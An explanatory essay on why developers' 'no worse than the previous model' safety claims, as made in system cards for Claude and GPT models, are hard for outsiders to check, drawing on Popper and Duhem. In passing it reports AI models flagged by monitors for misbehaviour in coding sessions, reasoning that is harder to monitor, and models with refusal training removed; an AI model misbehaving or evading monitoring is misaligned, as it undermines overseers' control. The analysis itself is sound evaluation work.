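# Why "no worse than our previous model" safety claims are hard to verify when outsiders cannot run the reference model

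## What a "no worse than" safety claim says

In its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, on the grounds that it was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with the same rating, and had shown no new worrying behaviour. OpenAI, another leading AI developer, argues in much the same way.

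A comparator claim is a statement that a new model, the candidate, is no worse on safety than another named model, the reference model. Here, Opus 5 is the candidate and Fable 5 is the reference model. "No worse" may refer to what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what users can get out of it with the developer's protections in place.

Developers usually make "no worse than" claims in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests at release. System cards grew out of model cards, which are short notes on a model's intended uses and test results. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that these documents now serve as a public case for releasing the model, even when the company doesn't publish the evidence that mattered most to its decision.

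A model's name can refer to more than one version. Developers save many versions during training, and each of these fixed versions, called a snapshot, has its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and often a dated name. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reports results for the final snapshot with safeguards unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

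Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. They include training to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limits on access, and account monitoring. Safeguards can change the result of a comparison between models. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 was far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing software exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Fable 5's classifiers detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, both in version 5.2 and in earlier versions. The claim "no better at hacking than Opus 4.8" would therefore be fair if it described Fable 5 as a product, but false if it described the underlying model.

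### Relative and absolute claims

In its plainest form, a comparator claim is R(C) ≤ R(M), where R(C) is the risk from the candidate and R(M) is the risk from the reference model. This is a relative claim. An absolute claim has the form R(C) < L, where the candidate's risk is compared with a fixed level L instead of another model's risk.

The thresholds in companies' safety policies are mostly absolute. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, if a well-funded team developing such weapons could use the model in place of the few experts they would otherwise have to recruit.

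Relative and absolute safety claims don't imply each other. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't give the baseline number of flags. OpenAI also reported that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. A model can therefore be better than its predecessor on one measure and worse on another, while also reaching an absolute danger threshold.

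A relative claim supports an absolute one only if someone has also established that R(M) < L. For Opus 5, that premise was Anthropic's earlier rating of Fable 5. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 may have been right, but the "very low" rating for Opus 5 rested on a rating that Anthropic no longer gave.

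The reference model's risk rating, on which the claim depends, can also be revised downward. OpenAI initially treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. It reversed that judgement in March 2026 because of a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. In the trial, 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the main workflow, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI then placed a new small model, GPT-5.4 mini, below High as well, because it judged the model's biology capabilities closely comparable to GPT-5's.

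How comparable the two models look depends on how refusals are counted. Mini scored lower than GPT-5 on three of four biology tests. But OpenAI had tested GPT-5 largely without refusals, whereas mini refused some of the questions, so it also scored mini with refusals counted as successes. Mini then scored higher than GPT-5 on three of the four tests, for example by 77.77% to 74.33% on a test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI kept its conclusion and gave more weight to the trial. That is defensible, since counting refusals as successes deliberately overstates mini's abilities. But the trial did not include mini, so applying its result to mini relies on the comparison between the two models.

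### Four kinds of comparator claim

The simplest kind compares a model with its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking "generally performs on par with gpt-5.2-thinking" on requests for disallowed content. (There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.) "On par" summarizes many results, so individual categories can improve or worsen while the overall result stays similar. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic called the model's results on its standard safeguard tests broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. In long conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Readers concerned about surveillance therefore need the separate figure for that category.

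Another kind of claim is that the candidate is less capable than a model the developer has already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2 and was "overall, less capable than Claude Mythos 5" in that domain. It had made a similar argument in May about Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos Preview. Lower capability is a good reason to expect no greater risk of misuse, because a weaker model gives an attacker less help, but on its own it is a poor reason to expect no greater risk from misalignment. A less capable model may still be more inclined to misbehave, which is why Anthropic needed the separate finding about Opus 5's behaviour. The ranking also took some judgement, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated chemical and biological tests, sometimes slightly better, and Anthropic relied on additional evidence to put Mythos 5 ahead.

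A third kind of claim treats two products as one model with different settings, and uses the results for one in place of results for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the safety results for GPT-5.5 "strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro", a version that uses more computing power on each question.

Last, a developer may claim that the safeguards are the same as before. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach to mitigation for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Safeguards that sufficed for one model may not suffice for a stronger one. Such claims also tend to have exceptions. For example, Opus 5 has the cyber safeguards of Fable 5, except that users at every access level may have it search source code for vulnerabilities.

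### GPT-5.4 Pro and its missing safety results

The stand-in argument led to an open dispute in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day with a system card that covered only Thinking. OpenAI sold the two as separate products and published separate capability scores for Pro. The Decoder lists an input price of $2.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-5.4 and $30 for Pro.

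In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that Pro had come out with no public safety results, though it was probably the best system in the world for several tasks that bear on catastrophic risk, including biological research. They discovered the problem after mistakenly spending $6,000 of compute to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Performance jumped markedly, but they could not check the result against OpenAI's own figures because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

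Readers corrected them, pointing out that Pro is probably the same model with extra machinery that runs several attempts in parallel and selects the best answer, and that OpenAI had not given such versions their own cards since at least o3-pro. One commenter gave what is likely OpenAI's reasoning: if the ordinary model is safe to release even when a malicious user builds machinery around it, OpenAI's own machinery cannot make it unsafe. Outsiders can build a rough imitation of Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best reply.

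The argument is decent if the tests of the ordinary model really covered such use. Mahajan and the co-author accepted the correction but kept their complaint. They replied that the most capable system on offer is the one that matters, and that OpenAI's pricing suggested that OpenAI, too, considered Pro much more capable. They also pointed out that OpenAI had run the biology tests separately on the Pro version of GPT-5, because the ordinary version was near the High threshold and extra computing could raise some scores. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro also needed separate tests, or whether OpenAI had run them privately. Neither Mahajan nor the co-author thought Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI runs classifiers around its models.

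The GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, reports separate tests of Pro where OpenAI judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. On one of these, a test of general biochemistry, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking by 1.35 percentage points and the Pro setting added another 6.94, so the ordinary version's score would have been a poor guide to Pro's on this test.

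The test is only loosely connected to weapons, and OpenAI regards it as a measure of general knowledge that correlates with biological risk. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz thought using stand-in results was fine in most cases, but he complained that the charts left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers could not see how much Pro had improved over the previous version. All this means that the assumption "same model, so same results" needs checking in each domain. OpenAI published no such check for GPT-5.4 Pro, though this doesn't make the model unsafe.

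### Why developers compare, and who relies on it

Absolute risk is very hard to measure. Nobody can directly observe how often a model would help someone build a weapon, so developers test for related skills. OpenAI cautions that such tests give only a lower bound on capability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Trials with real people also leave wide uncertainty. In the virology trial, the pooled estimate was that AI access multiplied novices' success by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Even when a developer has a threshold, outsiders may not know which score would cross it, as Mowshowitz complained about Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2.

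A comparison avoids part of the difficulty, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue recorded internal coding sessions from the same point. An automated monitor then graded the results for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. If the monitor misses one bad act in five for both models, both totals are too low by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, nearly all of it at low severity, and the rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models.

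But a test's errors may not affect both models equally. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that the step that removes personal details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other, and promised to investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer has to assume the worst case until it has investigated a flaw in its own test.

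Time is another constraint. Anthropic may omit its most laborious studies for models that do not push the capability frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. It gives the example of uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The system cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are dated May 28, July 24 and September 22, 2026, about eight weeks apart. Laboratory trials are hard to fit into that schedule. GPT-5, for example, joined the virology trial when it was already under way.

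The comparison also affects what Anthropic has to publish. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* quotes a company rule that requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of what has changed when a model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last general risk report. A finding of "not more capable" is informative, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it means this rule doesn't apply. That convenience isn't evidence against the finding, but it is a reason to want someone else to check it.

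Businesses and individual users rely on such findings to decide whether to move to the new version, and regulators use them to decide whether a release deserves a closer look. Researchers use them to judge how soon models might become dangerous, which is partly why Mahajan and the co-author wanted figures for Pro. Rival developers depend on them too. Samadi notes that in some Gemini 3 Pro comparisons, Google DeepMind used scores that other companies had reported for their own models. Developers do much of this testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes, and Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house.

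Outsiders often can't run the reference model, although the developer can run both. An outsider who sends the candidate a thousand risky requests and counts thirty harmful answers has measured the candidate's behavior on those requests, but still doesn't know whether the reference model would have given twenty harmful answers or forty. They therefore can't check the developer's claim, even if it is true.

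## The parts of the claim and what would refute it

The inequality R(C) ≤ R(M) leaves out two things that matter as soon as somebody starts testing: the conditions in which people use the models, and how much worse the new one may be before the claim fails. With both added, and with "new" for the candidate and "ref" for the reference model, the claim becomes:

R(new, c) ≤ R(ref, c) + d

R is a stated measure of risk, c is the conditions of use, and d is the margin, the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a marginal safety claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They write the condition as Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is the difference between the two systems and δ is the allowed difference, and they ask for a stated level of statistical confidence.

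Most claims cover several kinds of harm, each with its own inequality and margin. Exceeding the margin for any one kind refutes the whole claim.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1963) argued in *Science as Falsification* that observations support a theory only if its supporters have agreed beforehand which observations would refute it. For a comparator claim, this means fixing, before the test, the snapshot of the reference model, the measure, the conditions, the margin and the kinds of harm covered.

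### Five terms to fix

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model, Heron 2, "gives no more harmful answers than Heron 1". Heron 1 has had three versions, which gave harmful answers to 2.0%, 3.1% and 2.6% of a set of test requests. A tester finds a rate of 2.9% for Heron 2. That is worse than the first and third versions but better than the second, so the developer can reply that it meant the second. A claim that specified a dated snapshot of Heron 1, and whether its safeguards were on, would rule out that reply.

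The choice of measure gives the developer just as much room to favor its new model. Say the developer claims that Heron 2 is "less harmful" than a named snapshot of Heron 1. In 1,000 answers, Heron 1 gave 30 harmful ones, of which 3 were severe, while Heron 2 gave 20, of which 8 were severe. The developer can support its claim by counting all harmful answers, and it can choose that measure after seeing both counts. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports the average safety score and the rate of the most severe failures separately, because a good average can hide severe failures.

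Two figures can also share a name and measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment would tend to look better even if it did nothing, since fewer patients die in two years than in three. The paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the two quantities must be comparable, and each figure must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A precise figure can still fail the second condition. If a tester defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus", they could count such answers perfectly, but the count wouldn't measure harm.

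Developers can also avoid refutation by using tests as a stand-in for risk. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), writers of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, regularly replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. This is fine if the developer states the substitution and sticks to it. But a developer who treats a good score as evidence about real risk and dismisses a bad one as "only a benchmark" is avoiding refutation.

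Whether Heron 2 is no easier to misuse than Heron 1 "in realistic use" depends on how many times a realistic user tries each request. Suppose Heron 1 always answers the same 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while Heron 2 has an independent 0.8% chance of answering any harmful request each time it is asked. With one try per request, Heron 2 is slightly safer. With fifty tries, Heron 1 still answers only 1% of the requests, but Heron 2 answers about 33% of them at least once (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The developer can call either condition realistic. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rule for combining attempts as part of the definition of the quantity being measured, so results under different rules don't estimate the same thing.

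If the developer claims only that Heron 2 is "not meaningfully worse", the claim doesn't specify a margin. A rise from 2.0% to 2.9% is less than one percentage point but also a 45% increase, and neither description contradicts the claim. Even careful writers sometimes leave the margin out. Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that an updated system shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks, but a developer could meet that standard with a test too small to detect a degradation.

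Finally, the developer may claim that Heron 2 is "as safe as" Heron 1 without saying which harms it means. If a journalist then shows that Heron 2 helps people track a former partner, which Heron 1 refused to do, the developer can reply that it was talking about weapons and cyberattacks. The choice of harms can change the result in real tests too. Gautam and colleagues compared two families of language models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios written for Norway. At the largest size, Borealis failed critically in 15.3% of cases and Gemma in 22.8%. But on the scenarios about language, Borealis's critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's, so the claim that Borealis is no worse holds for the whole set but not for language.

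A developer may have good reasons to change a term after the test. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper allows scientists to change definitions but says they must then examine the changed theory as if it were new. He forbids unannounced changes in how people use a word. By his rule, Heron's developer may switch to the middle version of Heron 1 but must then run a new test, because it chose that version after seeing the result.

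### Who could refute the claim

Anyone can refute a comparator claim if its terms are fixed and both models are available. The Norwegian comparison comes close to this. Gautam and colleagues used models that run on local hardware and published their scenarios, settings and code. Their claims cover only a fixed set of scenarios, a fixed grading scheme, named models that question the candidates and grade the answers, and a set number of reruns. A critic can rerun the whole test, or use a stronger questioning model, and publish any contrary result.

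Suppose instead that the developer fixes all five terms but has withdrawn Heron 1. It claims that Heron 2's rate of harmful answers is at most 0.5 percentage points above that of Heron 1's January snapshot, but outsiders can measure only Heron 2's rate.

This claim is still falsifiable. In *Falsifiability*, Popper calls a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation, and this claim rules out a rate of 2.0% for Heron 1 alongside 3.0% for Heron 2. Popper separates this from whether a theory has actually been falsified, which he accepts only if there is a reproducible effect. Here only the developer could produce or reproduce the effect, so the public would depend on the developer to report a bad result.

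Nobody can refute the claim that Heron 2 is "broadly as safe as Heron 1 in realistic use". Even the developer, who can run both models, couldn't name a result that would prove it wrong. The developer can attribute more refusals to caution and fewer to better judgement about which requests are harmless. Popper had the same complaint about Alfred Adler's psychological theory, which could explain equally well a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

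Only claims of this last kind are strictly unfalsifiable, and real claims are seldom that empty. OpenAI's "on par" claim for GPT-5.4 Thinking named the reference model and the subject but set no margin, so a fall of forty percentage points would contradict it but a fall of one would not. Popper thought theories could be more or less testable, and this claim is testable only for large differences.

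An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful, and even true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's own example, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun, which at first made no predictions that could have refuted it. Astronomers later found ways to test it. A developer can make a vague safety claim testable much faster by stating its terms.

### Testing against a published figure

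An outsider who can't run Heron 1 might use the developer's published figure instead. Suppose the system card gives 2.0% for the January snapshot, the margin is 0.5 points, and Heron 2 scores 3.0% in the outsider's test. The claim then looks refuted.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups, which makes such refutations less certain than they look (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). When a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. As Gillies (1995) puts it in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, if a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur, then T and A can't both be true.

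In the Heron case, T is the developer's claim, and O is a score for Heron 2 of at most 2.5%, give or take sampling error. A includes the assumptions that the 2.0% figure is right, that the outsider's grader is as strict as the developer's, and that the requests and settings match. If Heron 2 scores higher, the developer can reply that the outsider's grader was stricter.

A failed prediction may be the fault of a background assumption rather than the theory being tested. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. In that case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit.

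Popper accepted a rescue of this kind if it led to new predictions that could fail. The complaint about the grader meets this condition because it implies that the gap should disappear if the developer's grader marks the same answers. Anyone can check that if the developer publishes its grader. The developer might instead say that Heron 1 would also score higher on the outsider's requests, but testing this requires running Heron 1. Duhem's problem affects every test, including the developer's own, but a party with both models can check many of the excuses that an outsider has to judge without testing.

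Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by "good sense". Gillies describes how the physicist Biot kept adjusting the particle theory of light, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air than in water. Logic didn't force him to, since he could have adjusted it again.

### From "no worse" to "safe enough"

Suppose the comparison holds. With a margin in the claim, a reference model that is merely below the acceptable limit L is not enough. It has to be below L by more than the margin:

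R(new) ≤ R(ref) + d and R(ref) + d < L, so R(new) < L

If the limit is 3.0, the reference model scores 2.8 and the margin is 0.5, the new model could score 3.3, above the limit, and still count as "no worse".

Lee and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of reference, and point out that many existing systems never went through formal certification. In their case study, an AI model replaces one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. The claim is that one official with the AI does no worse than two officials. But there are no correct scores to check against, only earlier human judgements that varied between reviewers. Even if the claim is true, contracts could still go to the wrong bidders as often as before.

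A year of use without harm is good evidence about frequent harms but poor evidence about rare ones. The same work gives the example of arguing that a new language model is safe because two earlier versions had run safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. But if a harm occurs at random once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that it won't occur in a given year.

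The evidence about the reference model must also still be valid. Anthropic based its "very low" rating for Opus 5 on another rating, which it later raised. A reference model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, because people discover new ways to misuse it. If a new attack works equally well on both models, the "no worse" claim remains true, but both models are riskier than the old rating suggests.

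The easiest premise to overlook is exposure, or how much people use each model. Suppose the old and new models each cause a serious harm once in 10 million queries. The comparator claim is then true, even with a margin of zero. But if people sent the old model 1 billion queries a month and send the new one 10 billion, the expected number of serious harms rises from 100 a month to 1,000. To hold the total at 100, the developer would have to cut the new model's rate to 1 in 100 million.

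| | Harm rate | Queries per month | Expected harms per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| New model, same rate | 1 in 10 million | 10 billion | 1,000 |
| New model, rate needed for the same total | 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 100 |

The new queries don't all add risk. If 9 billion of them would otherwise have gone to a rival model with the same harm rate, total harm hasn't changed. The developer can also say that the benefits have grown tenfold. That is a fair answer if "acceptable" refers to the balance of harm and benefit, but not if it limits the total number of harms. The total is the relevant measure for harms so grave that a single case is too many.

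### "Less capable, so no riskier"

This argument is straightforward if its conclusion is only that the new model falls below a capability threshold, as when Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with the stronger Mythos Preview. A conclusion about risk also requires assuming that risk rises with capability and that the two models have similar tendencies, safeguards and access.

A rough calculation shows why factors other than capability matter. The expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts, times the share that gets past the safeguards, times the chance that the model's help is good enough for the attempt to succeed. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts with the reference model, 2% get past the safeguards, and 20% of those succeed, for an expected 4 harms. If the new model is half as capable, only 10% of the attempts that get past its safeguards succeed, but if those safeguards let 6% through,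 the expected number rises to 6. If its safeguards are as good as the old ones but ten times as many people try, because the reference model was open to only a few customers, the expected number is 20.

Risk doesn't always rise with capability, either. Gautam and colleagues scored Borealis models of four sizes from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The models scored 4.6 at 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 27.9 at 4 billion, 42.3 at 12 billion and 43.7 at 27 billion, though the difference between the two largest was smaller than the variation between reruns. Many of the scenarios concerned healthcare and public services, where a weak model can probably do harm just by being wrong. We can infer little from these scores about weapons, where a weak model is likely to be less useful to an attacker.

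The same work offers better evidence that capability alone doesn't determine safety. It checks its scoring tool by comparing ordinary models with altered copies of the same size that had lost their trained habit of refusing. When the largest local model asked the questions and graded the answers, only one of the 30 runs with ordinary models had a score low enough to overlap with those of the altered copies.

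The argument from lower capability is strongest when the reference model would have been acceptable in anyone's hands without safeguards. A weaker model then adds little risk of misuse. If the reference model was acceptable only because of its safeguards, or because few people could use it, the developer has to show that the new model is protected just as well.

### When the developer compares its own models

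A developer with both models is well placed to compare them soundly. It can send each the same requests on the same day, under the same settings, and give the answers to graders who don't know which model wrote them. This removes many of the auxiliary assumptions an outsider would have to make. The developer can also compare versions without safeguards, which the public may never see. If it fixes the five terms in advance, its result may well be right, even though nobody else can check it.

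Developers also publish unfavourable findings. Samadi notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and released the model with stricter protections. Meta reported that Muse Spark had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards. These admissions are some reason to trust what the companies report, but they are weaker evidence about comparator claims, because each company was judging a single model against a threshold and explaining why it could release the model anyway. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5 on internal coding sessions is a better example, because it compared two models and the result went slightly against the new one. Outsiders still can't count the unfavourable comparisons that a developer decided not to publish.

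## Why outsiders cannot run the reference model

In May 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 to the general public after concluding that it "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Any customer could query Opus 4.8, but only Anthropic, a small set of partners and some invited testers could query Mythos Preview, so everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's figures for it.

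Limited release is only one reason outsiders may be unable to run a reference model, and what they lose depends on the reason. If the developer withdraws the model, people who used it keep their old results but can't run new tests. There may be no outside results at all for a model that was never released. The developer may also sell the model in a different form from the one it tested, or the model may change after its scores are published.

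### Withdrawn models

Developers retire old models from their APIs, the interfaces that let other people's software use a model. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

Old results are a poor substitute for the model because tests become less useful as models improve. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped a hacking benchmark called Cybench, on which recent models scored close to the maximum, and added two harder ones. Anthropic could also run the new tests on its older models. An outsider with only Cybench scores for a retired model would have nothing to compare with the new results.

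In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise gives outsiders no right to use the stored models. Anthropic explained that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in line with their number.

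The promise still matters for checking safety claims, because a developer can restart a stored model for an auditor or a court years later, which would be impossible if the model had been deleted. But the weights alone don't recreate the old product, which also included a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), classifiers and other software. To repeat an old test exactly, the developer would also need the old grader.

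Governments can also cut off access. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes one case in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A US export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for every user. It has since released later versions of both, but anyone who was testing Fable 5 when the order came had to stop.

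### When only the developer can switch off the safeguards

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's generally released models ship with safeguards. Outsiders who test these models may get lower scores than a developer that switched the safeguards off, and may also rank the models differently.

CyberGym, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software from a short description of each. Anthropic found that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of them on the first try and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, reproduced 73.1%. With safeguards, the figures were 1.0% and 7.1%. An outsider using the ordinary API would find the newer model worse at hacking, though it is better without the safeguards. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption from some of the safeguards, which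 would let a few of them get results closer to those without safeguards.

A tester can notice a refusal, but reduced performance is harder to detect. According to Simula, Anthropic also added a background measure that lowers its newer models' performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider's score might be lower than the developer's because of such a measure, because the developer set up the test better, or because the published score is wrong. Repeating the test on the public model wouldn't show which explanation is right.

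### References that change after release

OpenAI scores the latest version of an older model, which is fairer than copying a figure from an old document, but the reference in the new system card may then not be the model that the old card described. Suppose a model refused 99% of harmful requests at launch, its latest version refuses 97%, and a new model also refuses 97%. The new model is "on par" with the latest version of its predecessor but worse than the version OpenAI launched. An outsider who sees both figures for the old model can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

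*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%. A rival's model that answered 5% would have been worse than the March version of GPT-3.5 but better than the June version.

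The study became famous for a different result, that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the first draft had tested only prime numbers, and that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". So the model's behavior had changed, but the test gave little reason to think that it had lost an ability. A change in behavior is enough to matter in a safety comparison, because refusing requests is also behavior. Chen and his colleagues could compare the two dated versions only because OpenAI still offered both to developers.

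Later work turned this into a statistical test. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compared the answers of commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed by more than chance could explain. The model name a service advertises is therefore weak evidence of what it runs. But the test requires a trusted copy of the reference model. Outsiders had one for Llama only because Meta had published the weights, and they have no such copy of a GPT or Claude model.

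The way a developer tests its models can change too. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader of answers to single harmful requests. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, and the new one catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. In tests of longer conversations, Anthropic also replaced the model that plays the user, which made the simulated attempts at persuasion more sophisticated. Anthropic warned that the scores for earlier models may differ from those in earlier cards. These changes improve the comparison within the Opus 4.8 card, but readers can no longer check its scores for earlier models against the ones Anthropic published before.

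### Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, was the company's first for a model it didn't make generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic gave this as the main reason for restricting it. Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) had already reported on a draft announcement in which Anthropic described early access as a "head start" for defenders.

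Anthropic also let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for hacking, misuse of biology and loss of control. Most independent testers had no such access. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz left out his usual section on other people's benchmarks because they couldn't run any. Even the partners couldn't fully check a general safety claim, because terms that allow only cybersecurity work don't let them test the model on biology or honesty.

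Seven weeks later, Anthropic based several conclusions about Opus 4.8 on comparisons with Mythos Preview. The conclusion about biological and chemical weapons reduced testing the most. Because Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, it ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8 and relied on the uplift trials and expert misuse sessions it had already done for Mythos Preview. On nine general tests of life science skills, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did slightly to moderately worse on seven.

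However, Opus 4.8 outscored Mythos Preview on two of the automated weapons-related tests. In one, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. Under automated grading, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to the grading script, which it said had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. It added that it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its explanation of the difference may well be right, but an outsider would have to see Mythos Preview's answers to judge it.

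In the other test, a model is given measurements of some RNA sequences and predicts how well others will perform. Anthropic scores the predictions by how closely their ranking matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic then added a measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, arguing that only the ranking among the best candidates matters because a real designer would build only those. On this measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214.

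This is a good argument about which measure is better, but the measure was changed in response to an unwelcome result, so Popper's rule calls for a fresh test. Anthropic could run one, but outsiders couldn't, even on Opus 4.8, because the sequences belong to the company Dyno Therapeutics, which hasn't published them. The benefit of keeping them private is that no model can have seen the answers in training.

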